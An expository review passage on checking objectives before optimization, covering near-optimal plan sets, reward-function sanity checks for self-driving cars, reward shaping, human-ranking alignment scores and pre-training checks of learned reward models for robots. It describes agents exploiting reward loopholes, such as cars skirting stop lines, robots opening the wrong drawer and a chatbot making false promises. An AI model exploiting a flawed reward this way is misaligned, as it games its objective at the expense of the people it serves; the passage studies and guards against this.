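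One reply is to map the boundary of the whole near-optimal set. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) does this with 10% slack for systems that import fuels made with electricity. In a linear program, any mixture of two near-optimal plans is also feasible and near-optimal. For example, a schedule of 148 and 4, halfway between the clinic's optimum and the schedule of 136 and 8, serves 152 patients. Software can therefore let people explore the set with sliders, without solving the model again. Mixing plans doesn't work if a model contains yes-or-no choices, because a depot, for example, can't be half-opened. Even for suitable models, Lombardi and colleagues report that some mapping methods work poorly with more than ten variables of interest.

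*Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2025) uses people's preferences to guide the search instead. People pick their favorite plans from a first batch, software identifies the technical features those plans share, and a second search looks for more plans with those features. People don't have to explain their choices, which helps when the omitted attribute is hard to put into words. In a test on a model of Portugal's energy system, with 10% slack, the method produced more plans that matched the preferences. But Lombardi and Pfenninger invented the five preferences, such as low dependence on imports, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with real people.

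Reviewers also need a manageable number of plans. In one of the earlier studies that Bergup and colleagues discuss, stakeholders found the large set of plans hard to interpret. Sinha groups similar plans and presents a representative of each group, but warns that the representatives will be biased if the search was not thorough. An experiment that Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990) describe in *MGA* supports showing people a few different plans instead of many similar ones.

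*Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* (2023) proposes working out what all near-optimal plans have in common instead of listing them. A single run shows that any clinic schedule within 10% of the optimum, meaning at least 144 patients, must include at least 136 short appointments. A manager who finds that unacceptable can reject all of these schedules without reading them.

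Filtering out apparently wasteful plans can bring back the problem that Brill identified, because the waste may serve a purpose that the model omits. Van de Laar would discard a plan if another plan invests less in everything, and Bergup and colleagues changed their formulas to avoid plans that could be cheaper without becoming less distinctive. Similar filters would remove the clinic schedule with four idle hours, which is the best one if the model leaves out doctors' need for breaks.

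### Diverse policies for one reward function

The same idea applies to reinforcement learning. A developer could train several policies that all earn nearly the highest reward but behave as differently as possible, then ask people which they prefer. A strong preference between two policies with similar rewards would suggest that the reward function leaves something out.

The training methods exist. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) looks for a set of policies that is as diverse as possible, subject to each policy π earning at least a fraction α of the best attainable value:

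v(π) ≥ α v*

Setting α to 0.9 is the same as allowing 10% slack. The method compares policies by their successor features, which summarize how much of each listed feature an agent following the policy would encounter on average. As with the clinic's variables, the comparison depends on which features are listed. If urgency isn't listed, two policies that treat urgent patients very differently may count as identical.

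Few published papers seem to use such policies to audit a reward function. Most related research tries to make training work despite an incomplete reward. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (2019) addresses rewards that record only success or failure and therefore give full credit to an agent that succeeds by accident. Its method learns an additional reward that distinguishes among the successes, and judges that reward by how well the resulting policy performs on held-out problems. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that evaluates a policy against several possible reward functions, so that the policy spreads its behavior across them in proportion to the uncertainty. The paper also criticizes earlier diversity methods because they can prefer a more varied policy that earns less reward on average.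 Neither approach requires a person to compare policies and identify what the reward function omits.

Slack would be a severe problem for this kind of audit. In the earlier example of an agent with a faulty reward for an instrumental goal, the intended behavior earned only a fiftieth as much reward as staying at that goal forever. A developer would have to lower α to 0.02 before the intended policy counted as near-optimal. With α at 0.9, every policy in the set would spend most of its time exploiting the fault, however different the policies looked. Inspecting the optimal policy is a better check in this case, because an agent that never leaves the instrumental goal is easy to notice.

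## Can a hand-written reward function be checked before training?

Finding the best policy for a reward function usually means training an agent, which can take days and may still miss the optimum. But a developer can use the reward function to score behavior that no agent has produced yet. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at a task, such as a drive across town, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Given descriptions of two drives, a developer can often calculate their returns on paper and check whether the better drive gets the higher return.

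### Eight checks

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) includes this idea in a list of eight sanity checks. Its examples are about self-driving cars, but the checks apply to other tasks too.

| Check | Question | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Does the reward pay for a style of driving, and not only for results? | Reading the formula |
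| Preference orderings | Does the better of two drives get the higher return? | A calculator |
| Indifference points | At what risk of a crash do driving and staying parked score the same? | A calculator |
| Learnable loopholes | Does a trained agent misbehave in a way that raises its return? | A trained agent |
| Missing attributes | Does the formula omit something people care about? | Reading, and a list of what people care about |
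| Redundant attributes | Do two terms measure the same result? | Reading the formula |
| Trial-and-error design | Did someone adjust the reward until an agent behaved well? | Asking the designers |
| Incomplete description | Is the time step, the stopping rule or the weight on later rewards missing? | Reading the paper |

Redundant attributes, trial-and-error design and an incomplete description are only warnings. Failing any other check shows a problem with the reward function. (The 2021 version by Knox and colleagues counted missing attributes as a warning too.)

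Only the search for loopholes needs a trained agent, and simple arithmetic helps there too. If a trained car does something odd, the developer can calculate the return for that drive and for the same drive without the odd behavior. A higher return for the odd drive suggests a loophole.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, all published by 2021. They studied ten in detail and had to write to the teams behind nine of those because the papers did not fully describe the problem. They judged that all ten reward functions lacked at least one of eight necessary attributes, such as passenger experience or obeying the law, though they call this judgment highly subjective.

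### Does a crash score higher than staying parked?

To compare preference orderings, a reviewer needs two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way. In the pair Knox and colleagues chose, one car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and the other never leaves its parking space. Staying parked is useless but clearly better than a certain crash.

One of the ten reward functions came with CARLA, a driving simulator that researchers still use. It gives 1 point per meter of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts up to 0.00002 points for damage in a collision, up to 2 for entering the opposite lane and up to 2 for driving on the sidewalk. Suppose a car on a 1 km route reaches 60 km/h, swerves into the opposite lane halfway and is wrecked. Its return is

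500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501

The parked car's return is 0, so the reward function ranks the two drives in the wrong order. Wrecking the car reduces the return by only as much as losing 0.02 millimeters of progress.

Nine of the ten reward functions allowed this comparison, and seven of those nine ranked the crash above staying parked. Collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth.

These sums give every reward full weight, but most of the papers discounted later rewards during training. In the CARLA example, discounting would make the crash matter even less next to the progress that came before it. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a penalty that arrives after 30 seconds keeps only about 5% of its weight.

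Completing the route earns 1,003 points, so a car that can drive well has a reason to avoid crashing even if the reward function ranks outcomes in the wrong order. The mistake matters when a car cannot drive safely, perhaps because of heavy snow, and should stay where it is.

### How much risk does the reward allow?

A real car rarely has to choose between a certain crash and staying parked. It can set off and will probably arrive. The indifference point is the probability of success, p, at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected return:

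G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose a 10 km trip has a return of 100 if it succeeds and −10 if the car crashes halfway, and staying parked has a return of 0. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when 100p − 10(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/11. At that probability, the car completes one 10 km trip for every ten that end in a crash after 5 km, so it drives 60 km per ten crashes, or 6 km per crash. The reward function passes the comparison between a certain crash and staying parked, but any car that averages more than 6 km per crash still scores higher by driving.

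Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the two published reward functions that had ranked the crash below staying parked. One was for crossing road junctions, and the other, from a system called LeTS-Drive, was for driving through crowds.

| Reward function | Route | Parked | Success | Crash | p | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10 km | 0 | 100 | −10 | 0.09 | 6 km |
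| Road junctions | 20 m | −1 | 0.8 | −10.1 | 0.83 | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive | 40 m | −120 | −31.4 | −2,342 | 0.96 | 1.02 km |

Staying parked has a negative return in both published cases because the car loses points until its time runs out. (For the LeTS-Drive crash, the paper prints a return of −516, which leaves out a term for speed. The published values of p and distance match the full penalty of −2,342.)

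For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would score higher by driving than by not driving.

The comparison is a bit unfair. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, and the LeTS-Drive routes consist entirely of junctions and curves, where crashes are more likely than on an open road. But these differences explain only part of the gap. By the estimates above, the drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km per collision. Even if every collision happened at a junction and junctions were a kilometer apart, the teenager would pass through 2,000 junctions per collision, while LeTS-Drive has a collision about once every 26 short drives.

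A developer can also work backward from an acceptable risk to a penalty. In the 10 km example, a developer who demands 100,000 km per crash would have to set the return for a crash to about −1,000,000 instead of −10. Choosing the acceptable risk is harder. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, since governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $10 to its passenger, about 1.16 million successful trips would balance one death.

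The main objection is that a huge crash penalty can stop an agent from learning. An untrained agent crashes on most attempts, so it may correctly conclude that it should never move, and then get no practice. Knox and colleagues reply that the agent could start from a reasonably good policy, or developers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The small penalty would then be used only temporarily for training, and the true reward function would still reflect how much risk people accept.

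### Rewarding a style of driving

At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded heuristics as well as results. Their reward functions gave points for passing other cars, or deducted points for changing lanes, leaving the center of the lane or turning the steering wheel. Adding such hints is called reward shaping. The hints help an agent learn when the real reward arrives only at the end of a long drive, but they also change what it learns to do. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. One team reported that its racing cars missed the best line around the track partly because the reward kept them near the center.

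There is a safe way to give hints. The developer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for moving from s to s′:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Over a whole trajectory, the potential added at one step cancels the potential subtracted at the next, leaving only the initial potential, Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. The new return is therefore G − Φ(s₀). Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that this preserves the ranking of all trajectories from the same start, because their returns all shift by the same amount.

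For example, the potential could be the number of kilometers covered along the route, with no discounting. A car gains a point for each kilometer forward and loses one for each kilometer back, so it cannot collect points by driving in circles. If a drive can end, the potential must be zero in the final state. Otherwise, a car that crashes halfway keeps the points for its progress, which is the mistake in the CARLA reward function.

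Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail used shaping, which adds hints to the reward. None separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints could change the best policy.

### What later driving research did

The survey describes research up to about 2021, but later work has many of the same problems. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found nine publications whose reward functions ignored comfort, and called for a framework for validating rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still lists heading alignment and smooth steering among the common rewards. It also describes a small bonus for every moment without a collision. A parked car would receive that bonus too, so a developer who added it to fix the crash comparison might make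 staying parked the optimal behavior.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), which cites the survey, moves away from heuristics and trains a car almost entirely on how much of its route it completes. The full route is worth 100 points. A collision ends the drive and subtracts 1 point, while milder violations, such as speeding, reduce the points earned at that moment.

This reward function still fails the crash comparison. A car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 1 = 49 points, and a parked car gets none. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that a car early in training would not lose points for starting to drive. In a simulator benchmark, their car had about 85% fewer collisions with other vehicles than Roach, an older system with a more complicated reward. Failing the crash comparison is therefore a poor predictor of how well a car will drive when it has to. The benchmark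 does not test whether a car stays parked when it should.

Simplifying the reward also removed a loophole. Roach's reward function gives points for driving at a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in the simulator are red for much longer than they are green, so some cars learned to wait through a green light and collect more points at the next red one. The simplified reward has a fixed total of 100 points for the route, so waiting earns nothing.

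Other loopholes are much harder to see in a formula. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected in tests, the car had swung into the oncoming lane and driven around the stop line, which covered only the car's own lane. The formula looks reasonable, but the fault is in how the map represents a stop line. Someone using a calculator would have found it only if they had thought to score a drive through the oncoming lane.

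A missing attribute was easier to find. The reward function had no term for stopping at stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu. Reading the formula would have been enough to predict that cars would drive past stop signs on an empty road. The cars usually stopped only when another vehicle was coming. Of 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, 14% created a dangerous situation.

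The reward function for these cars also tolerates a lot of risk. The tests gave 0.25 points for each waypoint and deducted 1 + 0.1v points for a collision at v meters per second. Suppose a route has eight waypoints and the car drives at 10 m/s. Ignoring the small rewards for lane position and movement, a successful trip earns 2 points, a halfway crash earns 1 − 2 = −1 and staying parked earns 0. This ranks the outcomes correctly, but driving has the same expected reward as staying parked when the car has only a 1/3 chance of finishing. That works out to one crash per route length, which is about 400 meters if the waypoints are five seconds apart.

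Even a sound reward function can't guarantee good driving. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compared a simple reward function with a more complicated one over 100 billion training steps. Cars trained on either had few collisions among traffic that behaved like themselves, but adapted poorly to traffic that followed a different driving model.

### Is the objective wrong, or did the agent learn badly?

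When a trained agent does something absurd, the reward function may be wrong, or the agent may have failed to find the behavior that maximizes reward. If the problem is small enough, software can determine which by computing the best policy exactly. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates this with a teaching tool that runs in a web browser.

The agent moves around a grid of 25 squares. It starts in one corner and earns 10 points for reaching the opposite corner, eight steps away. If it falls into either of two pits, both four steps from the start, it normally loses 10 points and the attempt ends. It loses 0.1 points for any other step. Students can change these numbers. The discount factor is 0.95.

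If a student makes a pit worth R points, the discounted returns of the shortest paths are:

goal: 10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.38

pit: R × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 0.857R − 0.285

The two are equal when R is 7.774. Below that value, the best policy is to walk to the goal, and above it, the best policy is to fall into a pit. Jueng trained ten agents at each of two settings:

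| Pit reward | Return for pit | Return for goal | Best policy | Trained agents that chose a pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.0 | 6.4 | Walk to the goal | 10 of 10 |
| +20 | 16.9 | 6.4 | Fall into a pit | 10 of 10 |

The agents fall into the pit in both cases, but for different reasons. With the pit at +5, they kept falling into the nearby pit before they had learned about the goal. More exploration could correct this without any change to the reward. With the pit at +20, better training would only make the agents fall in more reliably. Jueng admits to first mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking.

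Walking to the goal is the best policy at +5 only because a discount factor of 0.95 preserves most of the value of later rewards. If the discount factor is 0.5, the return is 0.45 for the pit and −0.12 for the goal, so falling in becomes the best policy. A reviewer who knows the rewards but not the discount factor cannot tell which failure has occurred, so leaving the discount factor out of a paper is a serious omission.

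The usual method for such calculations is value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. This is easy with 25 squares but impossible for city traffic, which has too many situations to list. A developer can still solve a simplified version of the traffic problem exactly. If the best policy in that version is absurd, such as setting off in a car that is certain to crash, the reward function is wrong however well the agent learns.

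### Tuning by trial and error

Most developers rely on training instead. They write a reward function, train an agent, look at its behavior, adjust the reward and try again. Eight of the teams in the driving survey described their design process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

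This has the same weakness as repairing a model one absurdity at a time. The developer also tests the reward function with only one learning algorithm and particular settings, so the final version may suit that algorithm and work badly with others. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting.

The test used a simple simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can't eat while thirsty. Its task is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

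Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked them by how well the agents did the task. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, so a reward function's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another. With one reward function, agents spent about 94,000 steps without hunger during training at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

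Some of this instability may reflect real changes in the objective, because the discount factor affects which policy is best. Such changes can't explain the results for different algorithms, though. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 human-written reward functions, and tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

The 107 functions came from a study in which 30 experts each had an hour to train the best agent they could. Value iteration showed that 53% of the experts submitted a reward function whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts of food and water. One of them reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that relieving thirst mattered more than relieving hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst. The resulting rewards were:

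| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever. The agent is then hungry but rarely thirsty, so it earns 0.3 on about nine steps in ten and −1 on the other, an average of 0.17. Suppose the food is nine steps away. The agent can walk there at 0.3 per step, eat for about ten steps at 1 each until thirst returns, and then walk back at −1 per step. That makes 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if it never gets thirsty on the way to the food.

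Of the experts, 83% judged how good each situation was by itself, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time. Scoring whole trajectories would catch this kind of mistake, because the designer would have to add up the rewards.

Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 experts (68%) had overfitted their reward functions. They counted an expert as overfitting if an earlier, discarded version did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is broad, since a failure with any one of the algorithms was enough, and the study used only one simulated world. But that world was very simple, and the algorithms could have learned it without any hints.

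Knox and colleagues consider trial and error acceptable when a developer is tuning hints that are separate from the true reward, or changing the true reward after an agent's behavior reveals something new about what people want. Dantzig learned in the second way that his diet needed a limit on salt.

### Comparing the reward with human rankings

The crash comparison uses one pair of trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and their coauthors extended it to many pairs and summarized the result in a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person who knows the task ranks a set of trajectories, the reward function ranks the same set by return, and Kendall's tau measures the agreement:

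(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

In one driving example, a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4. The reward function therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, while most people would prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

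Every disagreement counts equally toward the score. Suppose another reward function ranks staying parked above a successful trip but agrees with people about everything else. It scores 0.67, the same as the first function, which favors a car that crashes on every tenth trip. A developer should look at which pairs the function and people rank differently, as well as at the total score.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners in the world of food and water. In each round, participants saw two reward functions and had to choose the one that would train the better agent. They chose correctly 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% when they also had a chart of the disagreements. Muslimani and colleagues also found that scores based on 12 varied trajectories closely matched scores based on 1,200, so ranking trajectories need not take long.

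However, the "expert" ranking in this study came from the task's true performance measure. The result shows that the score helps when the ranking is right, but a real expert may make mistakes or disagree with others. The score also can't reveal a loophole that none of the trajectories shows, such as a car driving around a stop line through the oncoming lane.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, harder test, in which eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see the returns of 15 pairs of landings and which landing in each pair an expert preferred, but only six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six people's reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five people's. With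 so few participants, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Choosing the weights didn't require training an agent, but it was still slow. Participants adjusted the weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it. This led the researchers to train a reward model directly on the expert's preferences.

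## Can a learned reward model be checked before training?

A reviewer can read a reward function with eight weights and notice that it lacks a term for comfort or safety, but a learned reward model may have billions of parameters, none of which is such a term. Developers usually train the model by having people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, then adjusting a neural network until it tends to score the preferred response higher. The finished model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Knox and colleagues' checks that involve reading a formula don't work here, but a reviewer can still examine the scores.

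One option is to find the responses with the most extreme scores, much as an operations researcher inspects an optimal plan. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token answer (a word or piece of a word) to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model gave its highest scores mostly to variations on love, wonder and joy, and its lowest to words such as "murderers", but also to "pathologist". The ten models differed widely, and Christian and colleagues found systematically low scores for references to some groups, including Black people and Jews.

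A developer would want to know this before training anything on these models. But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already allows about 16 billion two-token answers, so nobody can search longer responses exhaustively.

### Low error, bad result

Developers more often test a reward model by checking how closely its scores match people's judgments on responses that were not in its training data. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how far the optimized policy falls short of the best attainable true value.

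For example, suppose a clinic's chatbot falsely promises a same-day appointment in one reply out of 1,000. These replies are worth 0, but the reward model gives them 1. Every other reply is worth 0.6, and the reward model scores it correctly. The average error is only 0.001, but a chatbot that maximizes the score will make the false promise to everyone, and its regret is 0.6. The test misses this because it measures error on the replies the chatbot gives now, and optimization changes which replies it gives.

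Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a related lower bound. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the initial policy's responses, and let C measure how much a better policy concentrates on responses that the initial policy rarely gives. For any method that chooses responses using the reward model, there are cases in which it falls short of the better policy by at least

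¼ √(C ε²)

If the better policy always gives a response that the initial policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100. A typical error of 0.1 can then reduce the value achieved by at least 0.25, on a scale where the best possible value is 1 or more.

Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, is not enough either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two accuracy values, a reward model with the higher value can train a policy much more slowly than one with the lower value. The slower model gives nearly the same score to everything the initial policy produces, so its scores provide little signal for training. In experiments in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on a standard benchmark even correlated negatively with how much a reward model improved a language model.

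### The reweighting rule

To predict what optimization will do, a reviewer needs to know how it changes the frequency of each outcome. Developers often add a penalty for departing from the initial policy. Write qᵢ for the initial probability of outcome i, pᵢ for its probability after training and rᵢ for its score. Training then tries to maximize

Σ pᵢ rᵢ − β Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they diverge. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started.

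Suppose training moves a tiny amount of probability from outcome j to outcome i. Per unit moved, the objective changes by

rᵢ − rⱼ − β [log(pᵢ / qᵢ) − log(pⱼ / qⱼ)]

At the optimum no such move helps, so this must equal zero for every pair. It follows that rᵢ − β log(pᵢ / qᵢ) is the same for all outcomes, which gives

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(rᵢ / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, optimization multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales.

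Consider a robot that must open a particular drawer. It sometimes succeeds, sometimes opens the wrong drawer, and usually achieves nothing. With β = 0.5, the rule gives:

| Outcome | Before | Score | exp(score/β) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 40.6% |
| Wrong drawer | 10% | 0.7 | 4.06 | 16.6% |
| Other failure | 70% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 42.8% |

The success rate doubles, but the robot also opens the wrong drawer more often, because both outcomes replace low-scoring failures. A developer who tracks only the success rate will see only the improvement. The reward model in this example has perfect ranking accuracy, because it ranks every success above every failure.

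When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the initial policy's average, which is 0.37 here. As optimization gets stronger, the result depends more on which outcome scores highest. The next table shows what happens as β falls, first with the wrong drawer scored at 0.7 and then at 0.9.

| β | Success (0.7) | Wrong drawer (0.7) | Success (0.9) | Wrong drawer (0.9) |
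|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 17% | 38% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 21% | 50% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 15% | 42% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 94% | 6% | 21% | 79% |

The wrong-drawer failures eventually decline if successes score higher. If the failures score higher, the success rate rises and then collapses, as in the strong form of Goodhart's law. The penalty can also keep a rare error from becoming common. The clinic's chatbot would make its false promise in 0.2% of replies at β = 0.5, but in 75% at β = 0.05.

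### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues found this pattern in trained robots. Their main reward model, Robometer, takes eight camera frames and an instruction and estimates the probability that the robot has succeeded. In the drawer task, a simulated robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. In a wrong-object failure, the robot opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and fails the requested task. Luo and colleagues measured outcomes from the simulator's data, which the reward models did not receive.

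The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. As a control, Luo and colleagues ran the same training with a true reward based on how far the middle drawer had opened. They also tried a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and the training recipe that Robometer's developers had published.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
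|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True reward (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The control shows that the robot could learn the task without learning to open the wrong drawer. Wrong-object failures rose in all five main Robometer runs and in three repeat runs with new random seeds.

Robometer would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. If someone picks a success and a failure at random from the initial policy's attempts, the success has the higher score 85.0% of the time. (This measure is the AUROC, and guessing would give 50%.) Against wrong-object failures alone, the figure is only 53.9%. The other failures hide the problem because they are easy to recognize, at 91.4%, and make up 352 of the 424 failures:

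(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Luo and colleagues also used Robometer to rescore stored attempts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every score fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the top one. Robometer's score therefore depends on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names.

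The failure also occurred on a physical robot, where Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials for each reward using policies trained in simulation. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the initial policy to 24.2% with the Robometer policies, compared with 10.0% for the control. Success also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so the robot appeared to be improving. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-object failures between Robometer and the control is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points.

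In other experiments, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that determined its movements. One of these runs reached the stage where success collapses. In that run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

### The check, step by step

The reweighting rule uses only the initial policy's behavior and the scores it receives, so a reviewer can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues propose these steps:

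1. Run the initial policy once on the test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with.

In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so its score should be compared with the average for all attempts. Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so the check predicts that these failures will become more common during training. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, while a single training run took 5,040. On a physical robot, a person could label the videos.

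The competing attempts are harder to identify in the second task, where the robot must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so a decoy stack took the place of a correct stack. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. With a nearly identical decoy in that position, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct stacks scored 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that decoy stacks would increase, and training raised their share from 20% to 69%. After swapping the cubes, the researchers predicted no increase, and training eliminated decoy stacks.

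The check was right in all nine studies:

| Task | Reward | Predicted rise? | Wrong-object rate | Difference from control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | Yes* | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | Yes | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer | Robometer, published recipe | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, different initial policy | Robometer | Yes* | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer | Robometer, repaired | No | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
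| Stacking, decoy in favored position | Robometer | Yes | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, target in favored position | Robometer | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, two decoy colors | Robometer | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, decoy in favored position | Robometer, repaired | No | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

Luo and colleagues made the two predictions marked with an asterisk after training and the other seven before it.

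This is a good record, but it covers only two tasks and depends on choosing the right comparison. In the swapped stacking case, decoy stacks averaged about 0.52, above the 0.34 average for all attempts, so someone who used the drawer task's comparison would have wrongly predicted a rise. Predicting the case with two decoy colors also required assuming that the policy made one choice of position for both colors. A reviewer who understands the policy less well should expect some wrong predictions.

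The rule also predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Given how much training raised the score, it predicted that wrong-object failures in the drawer task would rise by 7.2 points, but the average rise over all eight Robometer runs was 10.2. For a reward that combined Robometer with a separate success detector, it predicted that success would rise by 27.7 points, but the gain was 15.5.

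### Repairing the images

A gentler optimizer only slows the growth of these failures, so Luo and colleagues changed the reward. After each simulated attempt, their software returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, re-renders the images and has Robometer score them. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now appears to have achieved nothing. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

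Training on the repaired reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as the control. In the stacking task, it eliminated decoy stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the wrong-object rate was 10.8%. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, and neither did a simpler rule that gave no reward if another object moved. Of the initial policy's 88 successes in the drawer task, 85 also moved another drawer by more than a millimeter, and training on that rule cut successes to 25.

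The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back. The repair also creates an omitted attribute. If the robot knocks a glass off the cabinet while opening the correct drawer, the software puts the glass back before Robometer scores the images. A developer who cares about the glass would need to add a separate penalty for breaking it.

### Failures that nobody has named or seen

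Reviewers can label a type of failure only after someone has identified it. Luo and colleagues knew to look for wrong-object failures because Robometer's developers had already reported that RoboReward gave high scores to robots that acted on the wrong object. A reviewer without this knowledge could look for failures by watching the highest-scoring attempts. In the study with a different initial policy, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, out of 20,992, were wrong-object failures. Most of those attempts came from policies already in training, but Robometer also tended to rank wrong-object failures above successes for the initial policy.

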